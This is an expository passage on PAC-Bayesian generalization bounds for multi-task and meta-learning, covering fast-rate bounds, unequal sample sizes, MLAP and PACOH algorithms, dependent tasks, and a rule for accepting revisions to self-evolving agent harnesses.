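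$$\sum_{i=1}^nm_i\,\mathrm{kl}\big(\widehat{\mathrm{er}}_i\,\|\,\mathrm{er}_i\big)\le KL\big((\mathcal Q,Q^n)\,\|\,(\mathcal P,P^n)\big)+\log\frac1\delta+\sum_{i=1}^n\log\big(2\sqrt{m_i}\big).$$

Here $\widehat{\mathrm{er}}_i$ and $\mathrm{er}_i$ are the training and expected losses on task *i*. If one training set grows and everything else stays fixed, the left side forces that task's two losses closer together, even if the other training sets are tiny.

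The bound's main weakness is its last sum, which includes a logarithm for each task. With 100 examples per task, each logarithm adds 3 nats. The total is 300 nats, as much as all the private divergences in the running example combined. A Catoni-style variant avoids these logarithms but needs a parameter for each task, fixed in advance.

The effect appears when half of the 100 tasks have 190 examples and half have 10, with the same divergences and training losses as before. For the observed tasks alone, a pooled square-root bound based on the harmonic mean gives 0.31. The old fast-rate argument, which scales everything to the smallest set, gives about 0.33. The new kl inequality gives 0.37, and the Catoni variant gives 0.29 with a natural choice of parameter. So a fast rate does not guarantee a smaller bound when many tasks have this few examples.

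### Whether every task or every example counts equally

Unequal training sets also raise the question of which average the team wants to guarantee. The *task-centric* risk gives each task the same weight. The *sample-centric* risk weights each task by its share of the data. With $N=\sum_im_i$ examples in all, the two are

$$\mathrm{er}^{\mathrm T}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathrm{er}_i,\qquad\mathrm{er}^{\mathrm S}=\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{m_i}{N}\,\mathrm{er}_i.$$

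The task-centric risk suits a team that must provide an equally good detector for every region. The sample-centric risk tracks the total number of mistakes more closely if the regions with the most readings so far will also supply most of the future readings.

The sample-centric case is also the easier one to prove. Every example has the same weight again, so Guan and Lu's coin-flip argument works for the pooled data, and

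$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\widehat{\mathrm{er}}^{\mathrm S}\,\|\,\mathrm{er}^{\mathrm S}\big)\le\frac{KL\big((\mathcal Q,Q^n)\,\|\,(\mathcal P,P^n)\big)+\log\frac{2\sqrt N}{\delta}}{N}.$$

With 190 examples in half of the tasks and 10 in the rest, this limits the sample-centric risk to 0.08. Much of the difference from 0.29 comes from bounding a different risk, in which the small tasks carry only 5% of the weight.

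### Two searches for a future task

To reach future tasks, *Fast Rate Bounds for Multi-Task and Meta-Learning with Different Sample Sizes* turns the kl inequalities into numbers in two stages. One stage finds the largest average expected loss on the observed tasks that the training losses allow. There are *n* unknown losses and only one constraint, so this is an optimization problem, which a standard solver handles. The other stage treats that average as if it were the training loss on *n* examples, each a whole task, and solves

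$$n\,\mathrm{kl}(r\,\|\,\mathrm{er})\le KL(\rho\,\|\,\pi)+\log\frac{4\sqrt n}{\delta}$$

for the largest $\mathrm{er}$, where *r* is the result of the previous stage and $\rho$ and $\pi$ are the meta-posterior and meta-prior.

When all training sets have the same size, the two kinds of risk are equal, so the learner can use the sample-centric inequality, which has only one logarithm. In the running example, the observed-task stage raises the training loss of 0.02 to a bound of 0.077, and the environment stage raises that bound to 0.27. The task-centric inequality has 300 extra nats and gives bounds of 0.11 and 0.32 at the same two stages.

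For equal training sets, little of this improvement comes from new mathematics. Guan and Lu's proof uses the same two kl inequalities, and their explicit formula gives 0.36 only because it relaxes both inequalities instead of solving them.

The sample-centric guarantee for future tasks is awkwardly scaled because it multiplies the loss on each new task by $m/m_{\max}$, the size of its training set divided by the largest possible size. If tasks have 190 or 10 examples with equal probability, the average weight is 0.53, so a bound of 0.20 on the weighted loss corresponds to a loss of 0.38 per unit of weight.

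With several tasks, imposing the kl and Catoni constraints together can give a tighter bound on the average loss than either alone, because each inequality rules out a differently shaped set of combinations of task losses. This does not happen with a single task, and the gain in the published examples is tiny.

### How much each step gains

The next table gives the values of the four main bounds for different amounts of data, with the loss and divergences held fixed. The row with 29 tasks roughly matches the size of the landmine data. The last column uses the two-stage search with equal training sets.

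| Tasks | Examples per task | 2014 | 2018 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 500 | 1.81 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.22 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.09 |

With 10,000 tasks, the 2018 bound barely improves on the 2014 one because the extra tasks do not tighten its task term. With 29 tasks, the small number of regions limits every bound, and better inequalities cannot do much about that. In the last column of that row, the observed-task stage gives only 0.04, and the environment stage raises the bound to 0.42.

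Published comparisons mostly agree with this ranking. Zakerinia and colleagues tested a deliberately small problem with linear classifiers in two dimensions and five examples per task. The true weight vectors were drawn from a Gaussian, and the learner transferred the centre of a Gaussian prior. Their bound was non-vacuous with 10 tasks, while the 2014 and 2018 bounds, Guan and Lu's fast-rate bound and two others were vacuous below 20. With so few examples per task, a good treatment of the task term matters a lot. Working in two dimensions also keeps the divergences small, so a deep network would need far more tasks.

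Guan and Lu compared bounds on MNIST digits with a fixed number of pixels swapped in each task. They trained on ten tasks of 60,000 images each and tested on new tasks of 2,000 images each. With 200 swaps, the average bound was 0.240 for the 2014 method, 0.197 for Amit and Meir's method, 0.189 for Guan and Lu's own kl method and 0.128 for their Catoni method. With 300 swaps, the kl method's bound was 0.359, worse than the 2014 method's 0.334.

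These figures must be guarantees for each new task, computed after its own 2,000 images have arrived, so they reflect the quality of the transferred prior as well as the tightness of the inequality. They cannot be guarantees on the transfer risk, because with ten tasks the environment term of the Catoni bound alone is at least 0.30 at $\delta=0.1$, whatever the learner does.

For unequal training sets, the 2025 experiments cover observed tasks only. One uses the CIFAR tasks and the compressed, pretrained transformer from the section on shared representations, now with training sets of unequal size. The guarantees on the error were:

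| Bound | CIFAR-10, task-centric | CIFAR-100, task-centric | CIFAR-10, sample-centric | CIFAR-100, sample-centric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square root | 0.307 | 0.595 | 0.300 | 0.595 |
| Fast rate, smallest set | 0.347 | 0.616 | | |
| Fast rate, kl | 0.272 | 0.591 | 0.265 | 0.593 |
| Fast rate, Catoni | 0.271 | 0.591 | 0.262 | 0.590 |
| kl and Catoni together | 0.270 | 0.591 | | |

The fast-rate bound helps on CIFAR-10, where the training error is small, but hardly at all on CIFAR-100, where it is large. The bound from the old proof, which depends on the size of the smallest training set, is looser than the plain square-root bound on both datasets.

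*Fast Rate Bounds for Multi-Task and Meta-Learning with Different Sample Sizes* shows the same dependence on the training error in a more controlled way. It uses 953 classification tasks with between 102 and 22,530 training examples, and makes them easier by adding a small multiple of the correct label to the inputs. The task-centric training error is 21.4% on the original data, where the square-root bound is 38.8% and the kl bound is 38.0%. The training error falls to 1.1% on the easiest version, where the square-root bound is 18.7% and the kl bound is 13.6%. The bound tied to the smallest set is 71.0% and 45.5%.

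### Why not just test on held-out tasks?

There is a much simpler way to get a guarantee for future tasks. Out of 100 tasks, the team sets 50 aside and learns a prior from the others. It then runs the base learner on each of the 50 and measures the loss on examples that the base learner did not train on. These 50 scores are independent, and each has the transfer risk of the learned prior as its expected value. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 0.95,

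$$\text{transfer risk}\le\text{average score}+\sqrt{\frac{\log20}{2\cdot50}}=\text{average score}+0.17.$$

This guarantee has no hyperprior, divergence or task term. If the average score is 0.05, the guarantee is 0.22, and the kl version of the test lowers it to 0.16. In the 2024 bound, the environment term alone is 0.18 for 100 tasks, even when the hyperposterior equals the hyperprior, which means the system has learned nothing.

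This argument for certifying the prior on held-out tasks is strong when tasks are plentiful. It is weaker when they are scarce, because the learner cannot train on the held-out tasks. If 50 of 100 tasks are held out, the guarantee covers the prior learned from the other 50 and no longer applies if the team retrains on all 100. With 29 regions, nine of them held out as in Pentina and Lampert's experiments, an average score of 0.05 on those nine gives a guarantee of 0.40 by the kl version. With similar losses, the two-stage bound in the table gives 0.42 for 29 tasks and lets the team learn from every region.

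A PAC-Bayesian bound can also help the team find a prior. A held-out score evaluates a finished prior, and the team can use the same 50 tasks to compare a few candidates if it divides $\delta$ among them, but not to search through millions of network weights. The bound allows that search because it holds for all hyperposteriors at once. The team can train by minimizing the bound's right-hand side on 50 tasks, then certify the result on the other 50.

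## Using the bound as a training objective

A PAC-Bayesian bound holds for every hyperposterior at once, so it holds for whichever one a search through millions of network weights produces. The clearance team can follow noisy gradients, stop early or even optimize a different formula, as long as it computes the theorem's right-hand side for the hyperposterior it finally uses.

### Shortcuts that lose the guarantee

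In practice, an optimizer rarely minimizes the theorem's right-hand side itself. The error rate has no useful gradient, so most training uses *cross-entropy*, the negative logarithm of the probability that a network gives to the correct label. The theorem needs losses between 0 and 1, but cross-entropy is 6.9 when that probability is 0.001. Amit and Meir train with cross-entropy and point out that a version clipped to the required range would still have a guarantee. Another option is to train with cross-entropy and compute the final bound with the error rate.

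The right-hand side also contains averages over random networks, which a program can only estimate by sampling. One draw per training step is enough to estimate the gradient, but the final value of the bound needs many draws and an added margin for sampling error. With 1,000 draws and a 1% chance that the margin is too small, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.05.

At test time, many implementations use the posterior's mean weights instead of sampling weights at random. For a binary linear classifier, this gives the same predictions as the majority vote, so the error is at most twice the expected error of a randomly sampled classifier. For a deep network, the predictions can differ, and the theorem doesn't bound the error of the mean weights.

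Tuned constants are easier to handle. If the team uses the observed tasks to choose the hyperprior's variance, or $\lambda$ in bounds where it must be fixed in advance, it only has to divide $\delta$ among the values it tries.

### MLAP: learning a prior for a deep network

Amit and Meir's algorithm is called MLAP, for Meta-Learning by Adjusting Priors. Its prior is a Gaussian that gives each network weight its own mean and variance, so a network with *d* weights has a prior with 2*d* parameters, collected in a vector $\theta$. Each observed task has a posterior of the same form, with parameters $\phi_i$. The private divergence is then a sum with one term per weight. If a weight has mean $\mu_P$ and standard deviation $\sigma_P$ under the prior, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ under the posterior of task *i*, its term is

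$$\frac12\Big(\frac{(\mu_i-\mu_P)^2}{\sigma_P^2}+r^2-1-2\log r\Big),\qquad r=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_P}.$$

The hyperprior is a Gaussian over $\theta$ with centre zero and a standard deviation of 2,000. The hyperposterior is a Gaussian around the learned $\theta$ with a standard deviation of 0.001. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Give the prior and every task posterior random starting means and small variances.
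2. Take a batch of 128 images from each observed task, and add a little noise to $\theta$, which amounts to drawing a prior from the hyperposterior.
3. For each task, draw one network by adding noise to the posterior's means, scaled by its standard deviations. Because the draw is a simple function of $\phi_i$ and the noise, the loss on the batch has a gradient with respect to $\phi_i$.
4. Combine the losses and divergences into the bound, and move $\theta$ and all the $\phi_i$ together one step downhill.
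5. After 200 passes through the data, keep $\theta$ and discard the task posteriors.
6. For a new task, start a posterior at the learned prior and minimize a single-task bound with $\theta$ held fixed.

The prior pulls every task posterior toward itself, and the posteriors pull the prior toward themselves.

MLAP does not quite match the theorem, because the environment half of the proof requires one base learner that treats observed and new tasks alike. MLAP optimizes the posteriors of observed tasks jointly with the prior, but it learns a new task's posterior after the prior is fixed. The two procedures would agree if training always reached the same minimum. Amit and Meir assume that it does, but training a deep network may not. This mismatch does not affect the guarantee for the observed tasks, because that half of the proof allows any posteriors.

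### Permuted digits

Amit and Meir tested MLAP on two environments of the kind described earlier, in which each MNIST task has its own order of labels or its own swapped pixels. They learned a prior from five permuted-label tasks, or from ten permuted-pixel tasks with 200 swaps each. Every observed task had 60,000 images. They then trained on 20 new tasks with 2,000 images each and measured the average test error:

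| Method | Permuted labels | Permuted pixels |
|---|---|---|
| No transfer, ordinary network | 2.82% | 7.65% |
| No transfer, random weights | 2.27% | 7.92% |
| Start from one earlier task's network | 1.07% | 7.95% |
| The same, with hand-picked layers frozen | 0.69% | 6.57% |
| Prior centred on the average of earlier networks | 2.72% | 7.63% |
| MAML | 1.16% | 3.77% |
| MLAP, McAllester-style bound | 0.91% | 3.40% |
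| MLAP, fast-rate bound | 0.75% | 3.54% |
| MLAP, variational Bayes | 0.85% | 3.52% |
| MLAP, 2014 bound | 82.8% | 74.9% |

Averaging earlier weight vectors worked well for the linear predictors used in 2014, but it gave no clear gain over training from scratch for the deep networks here. Two deep networks can compute similar functions with very different weights, so the average of their weights may be useless.

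The 2014 bound failed as an objective because its penalties are much larger than the training loss. Suppose a posterior needs a KL divergence of 1,000 nats from the prior to recognize the digits. With 60,000 images, the task term adds 1,000/245, or about 4.1. A network that guesses uniformly among ten labels has a cross-entropy of only 2.3, so the objective is lower if the posterior stays at the prior and the network guesses. In McAllester's bound, which takes the square root of the divergence term, the same 1,000 nats add only 0.09.

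The 0.75% is a test result and does not measure the size of the guarantee. The permuted-label network has 21,840 weights, so the hyperposterior covers 43,680 parameters. Its divergence from the hyperprior is about 14 nats per parameter, or 612,000 nats in total. With five tasks, this gives an environment term of about 277.

Amit and Meir's printed formula for this divergence leaves out the number of parameters and gives a total of about 14 nats. Even with that value, the environment term would be 1.5. The omission can also affect training, because a large constant inside a square root reduces the effect of changes in the other terms. With a private divergence of 1,000 nats, the pull toward the prior is about 24 times weaker with the full constant than with the printed one.

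### Which layers stay fixed, and when transfer hurts

The learned variances determine which weights a new task can easily change. If the prior's standard deviation for a weight is 1, moving that weight by 0.1 adds 0.005 nats to the KL term. If the standard deviation is 0.01, the same move adds 50 nats.

For permuted labels, the learned prior had low variance in the lower layers and high variance in the output layer, so the features for recognizing shapes carried over to new tasks and only the mapping from shapes to labels was relearned. For permuted pixels the pattern was reversed, with a nearly fixed output layer and higher variance in the layers near the input. Amit and Meir did not specify which layers to share. On permuted pixels, their algorithm did much better than manually freezing every layer except the first.

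The divergence formula shows where these variances come from. If only the average private divergence mattered, the best variance for each weight would be

$$\sigma_{P}^2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(\sigma_i^2+(\mu_i-\mu_P)^2\Big),$$

with $\mu_P$ the average of the task means. A weight that takes the same value in every task gets a narrow prior, and one that varies gets a wide prior. Amit and Meir illustrate this with two toy tasks, which are to estimate the points (2, 1) and (4, 1) from noisy data. The learned prior settles near (3, 1) and is wide in the first coordinate and narrow in the second.

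The same formula may explain why a prior learned from very few tasks can increase the error on new ones. With one observed task, the squared differences are zero, so the prior is narrow everywhere, including in an output layer that has learned one particular order of labels. Amit and Meir measured this negative transfer in the permuted-label environment, where a prior learned from one or two tasks gave a higher error on new tasks than learning from scratch, which gave 2.27%. The prior helped when it was learned from three tasks, and further tasks improved it. In the permuted-pixel environment, the number of tasks needed for the prior to help grew with the number of pixel swaps.

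The hyperprior should in principle protect against this overfitting to a few tasks, but MLAP's hyperprior is too broad. For example, setting a weight's log-variance to −10 adds only about 0.00001 nats to the shared divergence.

### PACOH: an optimal hyperposterior in closed form

MLAP must store a posterior for every observed task, so its memory use grows with the number of tasks. Its two levels of learning also depend on each other, since the best posteriors depend on the prior and vice versa. *PACOH* (Rothfuss, Fortuin and colleagues, 2020), short for "PAC-optimal hyper-posterior", removes the lower level by solving it exactly.

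The derivation starts from a bound with the same linear form as the 2014 bound, with free parameters $\beta$ for the task level and $\lambda$ for the environment level. The base learner is the Gibbs posterior from the previous section, with $\beta$ in place of $\alpha m$. For task *i*, its training loss and weighted private divergence sum to $-\frac1\beta\log Z_i(P)$, where $Z_i(P)$ is the average of $e^{-\beta\,\widehat{\mathrm{er}}_i(h)}$ over predictors *h* drawn from *P*.

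The task posteriors drop out, and the bound becomes

$$\mathrm{er}(\mathcal Q)\le-\frac1{n\beta}\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbf E_{P\sim\mathcal Q}\log Z_i(P)+\Big(\frac1\lambda+\frac1{n\beta}\Big)KL(\mathcal Q\,\|\,\mathcal P)+\mathrm{const}.$$

This is again an average plus a multiple of a divergence, so the argument that gave the Gibbs posterior also gives the best hyperposterior:

$$\mathcal Q^*(P)\;\propto\;\mathcal P(P)\prod_{i=1}^nZ_i(P)^{\lambda/(\lambda+n\beta)}.$$

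If the loss is the negative log-likelihood and $\beta=m$, then $Z_i(P)$ is the *marginal likelihood* of task *i*, the probability of the task's data under the prior *P*. An ordinary hierarchical Bayesian analysis multiplies these likelihoods together, whereas PACOH with $\lambda=n$ first raises each one to the power $1/(m+1)$.

The difference is large in one of the test environments, which contains five calibration sessions of SwissFEL, an X-ray laser, with 200 measurements each. Suppose one prior explains the measurements better than another by an average of 0.1 nats each, or 100 nats in total. If the two priors had equal hyperprior weight, the Bayesian analysis would favour the better one by a factor of $e^{100}$, and PACOH would favour it by $e^{100/201}$, about 1.6. The thousand measurements come from only five sessions, so they provide little information about a sixth.

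These values of $\lambda$ and $\beta$ limit the guarantee because, for losses between 0 and 1, the constant in the bound never falls below 1/4, however many tasks and examples there are. Choosing $\lambda=\sqrt n$ and $\beta=\sqrt m$ lets the constant go to zero but gives the divergences more weight.

### Computing with a few particles

The formula for $\mathcal Q^*$ omits only a normalizing constant, which does not affect the gradient of $\log \mathcal Q^*$. Rothfuss and colleagues use this gradient in Stein variational gradient descent to approximate $\mathcal Q^*$ with a small set of priors called *particles*. The particles start as random draws from the hyperprior. At each step, every particle moves in a direction that combines the gradients at its own position and at its neighbours' positions, while a repulsion term keeps the particles from collapsing onto one point. For a new task,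 each particle serves as the prior for one posterior, and the final prediction averages over these posteriors.

For Gaussian processes, a standard probabilistic model for regression, the marginal likelihood has a closed form. For neural networks, Rothfuss and colleagues estimate it by drawing five networks from the prior and averaging $e^{-\beta\,\widehat{\mathrm{er}}_i}$ over them. The logarithm of this estimate is too low in expectation, so the estimated bound is conservative, meaning too high in expectation. Using a single draw would amount to pooling the examples of all tasks into one dataset, and the prior would capture nothing about how tasks differ.

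The theorem's guarantee holds for the exact $\mathcal Q^*$ but not for the ten particles that replace it, because a distribution over ten priors has infinite divergence from a continuous hyperprior.

PACOH also extends the theory to unbounded losses such as squared error and log-likelihood. In place of a limited range, it assumes that a loss is *sub-gamma*, meaning roughly that very large deviations are no more likely than under a gamma distribution with variance factor $s^2$ and scale *c*. Within tasks, the term $\beta/8m$ for bounded losses then becomes

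$$\frac{\beta s^2}{2m\,(1-c\beta/m)}.$$

A similar term replaces $\lambda/8n$ at the environment level. The constants $s$ and $c$ depend on the unknown data distributions, so the team cannot compute this bound from its data. The constants must also cover predictors drawn from poor priors, because the assumption concerns draws from the hyperprior. So a very broad hyperprior can make $s^2$ very large.

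### Does the hyperprior help?

The experiments with PACOH test the upper-level penalty more directly than those with MLAP, because one baseline learns a Gaussian-process prior by maximizing the same marginal likelihoods without a hyperprior. The next table shows the root mean squared error on new SwissFEL sessions and the accuracy on Omniglot, where each of the 30 observed tasks is to distinguish five letters of one alphabet, given five examples of each.

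| Method | SwissFEL error | Omniglot accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, no transfer | 0.876 | |
| Gaussian process, no hyperprior | 0.974 | |
| Gaussian process, PACOH | 0.376 | |
| Bayesian network, no transfer | 0.529 | 79.5% |
| MAML | 0.730 | 69.3% |
| MLAP | 0.486 | 70.0% |
| Bayesian network, PACOH | 0.372 | 88.5% |

With five observed tasks, learning the Gaussian-process prior without a hyperprior was worse than not transferring at all. On synthetic data, that method did much better on observed tasks than on new ones when it had fewer than about 100 tasks, but the gap closed with more tasks. PACOH showed hardly any gap. Compared with the Bayesian network without transfer, MAML did worse in both columns and MLAP did worse on Omniglot.

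On temperature data from 36 sensors, however, the Gaussian process without a hyperprior had a slightly lower error than PACOH, 0.058 against 0.065. The Omniglot accuracy of 88.5% also has a standard deviation of 9 percentage points.

Rothfuss, Josifoski and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable PAC-Bayesian Meta-Learning via the PAC-Optimal Hyper-Posterior*, extend the earlier paper with more approximations and a comparison with single-task bounds. They observe that later, tighter Catoni-style bounds have no closed-form hyperposterior and have not led to better algorithms.

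### Choosing the next experiment

A good prior is especially useful when each data point takes a lot of time or money to collect. *Bayesian optimization* searches for the best settings of a process by fitting a probabilistic model to past trials and using it to choose the next one. Rothfuss and colleagues applied PACOH to a step in vaccine design, finding peptides that bind strongly to a particular immune-system protein. They learned a prior from five genetic variants of the protein and tested it on the variant least similar to those. With this prior, the search came close to the best of more than 800 candidates in fewer than ten trials.

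Rane, Yamana and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Aware Collaborative and Distributed Bayesian Optimization*, use PACOH for factories or laboratories that will not share raw data. The logarithm of $\mathcal Q^*$ is a sum with one term per task, so each site can compute the gradient of its own term and send only that gradient to a coordinator. Up to rounding, the update is the same as if all the data were in one place.

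The experiments simulated five sites with related but different objectives, using 100 trials per site and ten repetitions. On the hardest of four test functions, the final distance from the optimum, on a normalized scale, was 0.58 when each site worked alone and 0.03 when the sites shared a prior. On a model of aircraft wing weight, sharing the prior reduced the distance from 0.017 to zero. An attacker could use the gradients to reconstruct which settings a site had tried, so the gradients are less private than they seem.

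The PAC-Bayesian guarantee does not apply to this use. Each site chooses its next trial based on earlier results, so the trials are not independent draws. The sites are also the observed tasks, and no future task is involved.

### Separating the starting point from the regularizer

In MLAP, training on a new task starts from the means of the learned prior, and the divergence term then penalizes the posterior for moving away from that prior. The same distribution may not be best for both purposes. The 2024 framework of Zakerinia and colleagues lets a learning algorithm consist of two distributions, $P_0$ for the starting point and $P_1$ for the penalty.

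They tested this on the two MNIST environments with much less data: ten observed tasks of 600 images each, and 20 new tasks of 100 images each. For the first 100 passes through the data, the system learned a single distribution for both jobs. It then froze $P_0$, restarted the task posteriors from it, and learned $P_1$ over another 100 passes. The total amount of training was the same as for MLAP. The test errors were:

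| Method | Permuted labels | Shuffled pixels |
|---|---|---|
| No transfer | 19.6% | 28.9% |
| Amit and Meir's bound | 13.7% | 9.9% |
| Separate $P_0$ and $P_1$ | 7.9% | 9.9% |
| The same objective, with $P_1$ for both jobs | 15.5% | 10.1% |

Using separate distributions for the two jobs nearly halved the error on permuted labels. It made no difference on shuffled pixels, where the system learned almost identical distributions for both. The last row indicates that the gain came from the separation rather than the newer bound. With one distribution used for both jobs, the newer bound gave an error of 15.5% and the older one 13.7%, a difference well within the uncertainty of about four points on each.

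### Test error as evidence for a bound

Amit and Meir conclude from the difference between 0.75% and 82.8% that tighter bounds lead to better learning, but the variational Bayes result in the same table suggests a simpler explanation for the difference.

*Variational Bayes* fits a simple distribution to the exact posterior of an assumed probabilistic model. It involves no bound on future loss. Divided by *nm*, its objective is

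$$\text{average training loss}+\frac1{nm}\Big(KL(\mathcal Q\,\|\,\mathcal P)+\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbf E_{P\sim\mathcal Q}KL(Q_i\,\|\,P)\Big),$$

with the negative log-likelihood as the loss. On permuted labels its error of 0.85% lay between those of the two tighter PAC-Bayesian objectives, and on permuted pixels all three were about equal.

What the successful objectives share is a light penalty. Consider a task with 60,000 images whose posterior is 1,000 nats from the prior. Leaving aside the shared divergence under the square root, one more private nat adds the following to that task's objective:

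| Objective | Added by one more nat |
|---|---|
| 2014 bound | 0.0041 |
| McAllester-style bound | 0.000046 |
| Variational Bayes | 0.000017 |

The 2014 proof allows any $\lambda$ fixed in advance. If Pentina and Lampert had used $\lambda = nm$ at the task level instead of $n\sqrt{\bar m}$, each private nat would add exactly as much as it does in variational Bayes, and the constants would rise by about 1/8. PACOH uses this weighting in a bound of the same linear form, and it trains well. The 82.8% is therefore mainly due to the choice of $\lambda$.

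A relatively tight bound can also fail completely as a training objective. In the running example with small divergences, Guan and Lu's fast-rate bound was 0.36 and Amit and Meir's was 0.60. But as an objective on the small permuted-label tasks, Guan and Lu's bound gave an error of 89.9%, no better than guessing. Their penalty contains a term proportional to the divergence, which is enormous for a deep network, so the optimizer mostly reduces the divergence rather than the error on the digits. *A General framework for PAC-Bayes Bounds for Meta-Learning* (2022) presents another bound for use with MLAP's procedure. Zakerinia and colleagues corrected how its gradients were computed and found an error of 90.1% on the same tasks.

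An objective can work well even when it is not a bound. Zakerinia and colleagues found that Amit and Meir's code calculated its divergences incorrectly, and later papers had copied the mistake along with the code. The test errors still measure the performance of what that code learned, but they cannot confirm a theorem whose bound the code did not compute.

A direct test would compare the bound's value with the loss on new tasks. For the system that reached 7.9%, the meta-posterior's divergence is roughly 960,000 nats. With ten observed tasks, the environment term is therefore about 220.

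## When tasks are not independent draws from one environment

Clearance teams rarely pick regions at random. They finish one valley before starting the next, so the tasks are not independent, and the ground changes as they move, so the tasks do not all come from the same environment. These two violations invalidate different steps of the 2014 proof.

The half of the proof that treats whole tasks as observations assumes that they are independent draws from one environment. When tasks depend on one another, the average of $e^{\lambda\Delta(f)}$ no longer splits into a product with one factor per task. When the environment shifts, the average can still split this way, but the mean loss on an observed task no longer equals the expected loss on a future one. The half of the proof that pools examples needs neither independent tasks nor a fixed environment.

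### Low loss in one valley, high loss elsewhere

In this example, the two equally common types of region from the earlier environment are sand and clay. Detector *a* is right only on sand, and detector *b* only on clay. Each valley has only one type of soil. The team surveys 100 regions, all in one sandy valley, and takes 100 readings in each. It gives equal weight to two candidate priors, one with all its mass on *a* and the other with all its mass on *b*. Its base learner returns the prior unchanged.

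The team picks *a*, with a shared divergence of $\log 2$ nats and no private divergence. The loss is zero on the training data and on fresh readings from the 100 regions, but the expected loss on a region drawn from the whole environment is 0.5. The 2014 formula with $\delta=0.05$ gives an upper bound of 0.47 on this expected loss, or 0.06 with 10,000 regions from the same valley. In a clay valley, the team picks *b* and the numbers are the same. The bound therefore fails for every collection of this kind, although $\delta=0.05$ should limit failures to one collection in twenty.

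The 100 deviations in $\Delta(f)$ are identical, so Hoeffding's lemma bounds the average of $e^{\lambda\Delta(f)}$ only by $e^{\lambda^2/8}$, instead of $e^{\lambda^2/(8n)}$. This bound does not depend on $n$, so surveying more of the valley does not tighten it.

A shift in the environment can be even worse. If the team draws its 100 regions independently from a sandy plain and then moves to a clay one, the observed loss is 0 and the future loss is 1. The bound still holds for the expected loss on another sandy region, but it does not apply to regions of the clay plain.

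### How many tasks dependent tasks are worth

Pentina and Lampert, in *Lifelong Learning with Non-i.i.d. Tasks* (2015), prove one bound for dependent tasks from a fixed environment and another for an environment that changes. For dependent tasks they use a *dependency graph*, which has one point per task and a line between any two tasks that depend on each other. Tasks with no lines between them can then serve as an independent sample.

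Tasks in such a group must be mutually independent, although the paper defines the graph using only pairs of tasks. Ten coin flips can assign soil types to 1,023 regions so that any two regions are independent, yet all 1,023 are sandy in about one in 1,000 collections. A graph based on pairs has no lines between these regions, and with $\delta=0.0005$ the resulting bound fails about twice as often as $\delta$ allows.

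The team gives each group a weight between 0 and 1, so that the weights of the groups containing any given task add up to 1. The sum *w* of all the weights is the *chromatic weight*, and $n/w$ acts as the effective number of tasks. For example, suppose five regions surround a lake and each depends on its two neighbours. There are five pairs of non-neighbouring regions, and each region is in two of them. Giving every pair a weight of one half makes $w=2.5$, so the effective number of tasks is $5/2.5=2$.

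With *k* groups and *m* examples per task, the theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every hyperposterior satisfies

$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{er}(\mathcal Q)\le\widehat{\mathrm{er}}(\mathcal Q)&+\sqrt{\frac wn}\Big(KL(\mathcal Q\,\|\,\mathcal P)+\frac18+\log\frac{2k}{\delta}\Big)\\&+\frac1{n\sqrt m}\Big(KL(\mathcal Q\,\|\,\mathcal P)+\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbf E_{P\sim\mathcal Q}KL(Q_i\,\|\,P)+\log\frac2\delta\Big)+\frac1{8\sqrt m}.\end{aligned}$$

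The task term is the same as in the 2014 bound. The environment term has $n/w$ in place of $n$, plus a $\log k$. To derive this term, Pentina and Lampert write the gap between future and observed tasks as a weighted average of gaps, one per group. The 2014 argument applies within each group, and a union bound over the $k$ groups adds the $\log k$. If the tasks are independent, one group holds them all, so $w=k=1$ and the bound reduces to the 2014 bound.

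Suppose the 100 tasks in the running example are regions, four from each of 25 valleys. Dividing them into four groups, each with one region from every valley, gives $w=4$ and 25 effective tasks. The environment term rises from 0.88 to 2.04, and the whole bound rises from 1.22 to 2.38. The larger $\lambda$ that helped in earlier sections is now $5\sqrt{n/w}$ and gives a bound of 0.87, compared with 0.58 for independent tasks.

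Because of the $\log k$, discarding data can lower the bound, which it should not do. Pentina and Lampert point out that their theorem also applies to any subset of the tasks that the team fixes in advance. If the team keeps one region per valley, discarding three quarters of the data, and the average loss and divergences stay the same, the bound falls from 2.38 to 2.13. It falls only because a single group needs no union bound. When the groups are of equal size, averaging the exponentials over the groups and using Markov's inequality once avoids the $\log k$, and the full data then give 2.10.

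A better reason to drop a task is that doing so can increase the effective number of tasks. If 99 regions are independent of one another but all depend on the hundredth, then $w=2$ and the effective number is 50. Dropping the hundredth region raises it to 99.

Pentina and Lampert use the example of predicting the outcomes of chess games, where games that share a player depend on each other. A tournament in which each of 20 players meets every other once has 190 games. Any one player's 19 games all depend on each other, so *w* is at least 19. The tournament can also be scheduled as 19 rounds of ten games in which each player plays once per round, so *w* is exactly 19, and the 190 games count as ten independent games.

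The graph does not record how strong a dependence is. If one wet season affects every region, even negligibly, every pair of regions gets a line and the effective number of tasks is 1. The team must also know the graph before it sees the data. If the graph is missing a line that belongs there, the guarantee is invalid.

### Repeated runs of the same task

Repeated measurements of one task are an extreme case of dependence. They matter for AI agents because rerunning an agent on an old task is much easier than finding a new task. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that keep a language model's weights fixed but revise the software around it, such as its prompts, memory and tools. After each round, the system either adopts or rejects a proposed revision.

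For this decision they give a rule with a guarantee. In each of *T* rounds, the system compares up to *K* candidate revisions with the current version on *m* fresh, independent tasks. With losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true change in loss for every candidate is at most the measured change plus

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\log(KT/\delta)}{m}}.$$

The system adopts a revision only if this upper limit is negative. With five candidates, 20 rounds, $\delta=0.05$ and 100 tasks, the margin is 0.39. Reducing it to 0.05 takes about 6,100 fresh tasks per round.

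Wei and colleagues stress that the number of independent tasks determines the sample size, while additional runs only reduce the noise in each task's score. Running the agent 50 times on each of 100 tasks produces 5,000 results, but the margin stays at 0.39. The dependency graph gives the same result, since the 50 runs of a task are all mutually dependent, so $w=50$ and the effective sample size is $5{,}000/50=100$.

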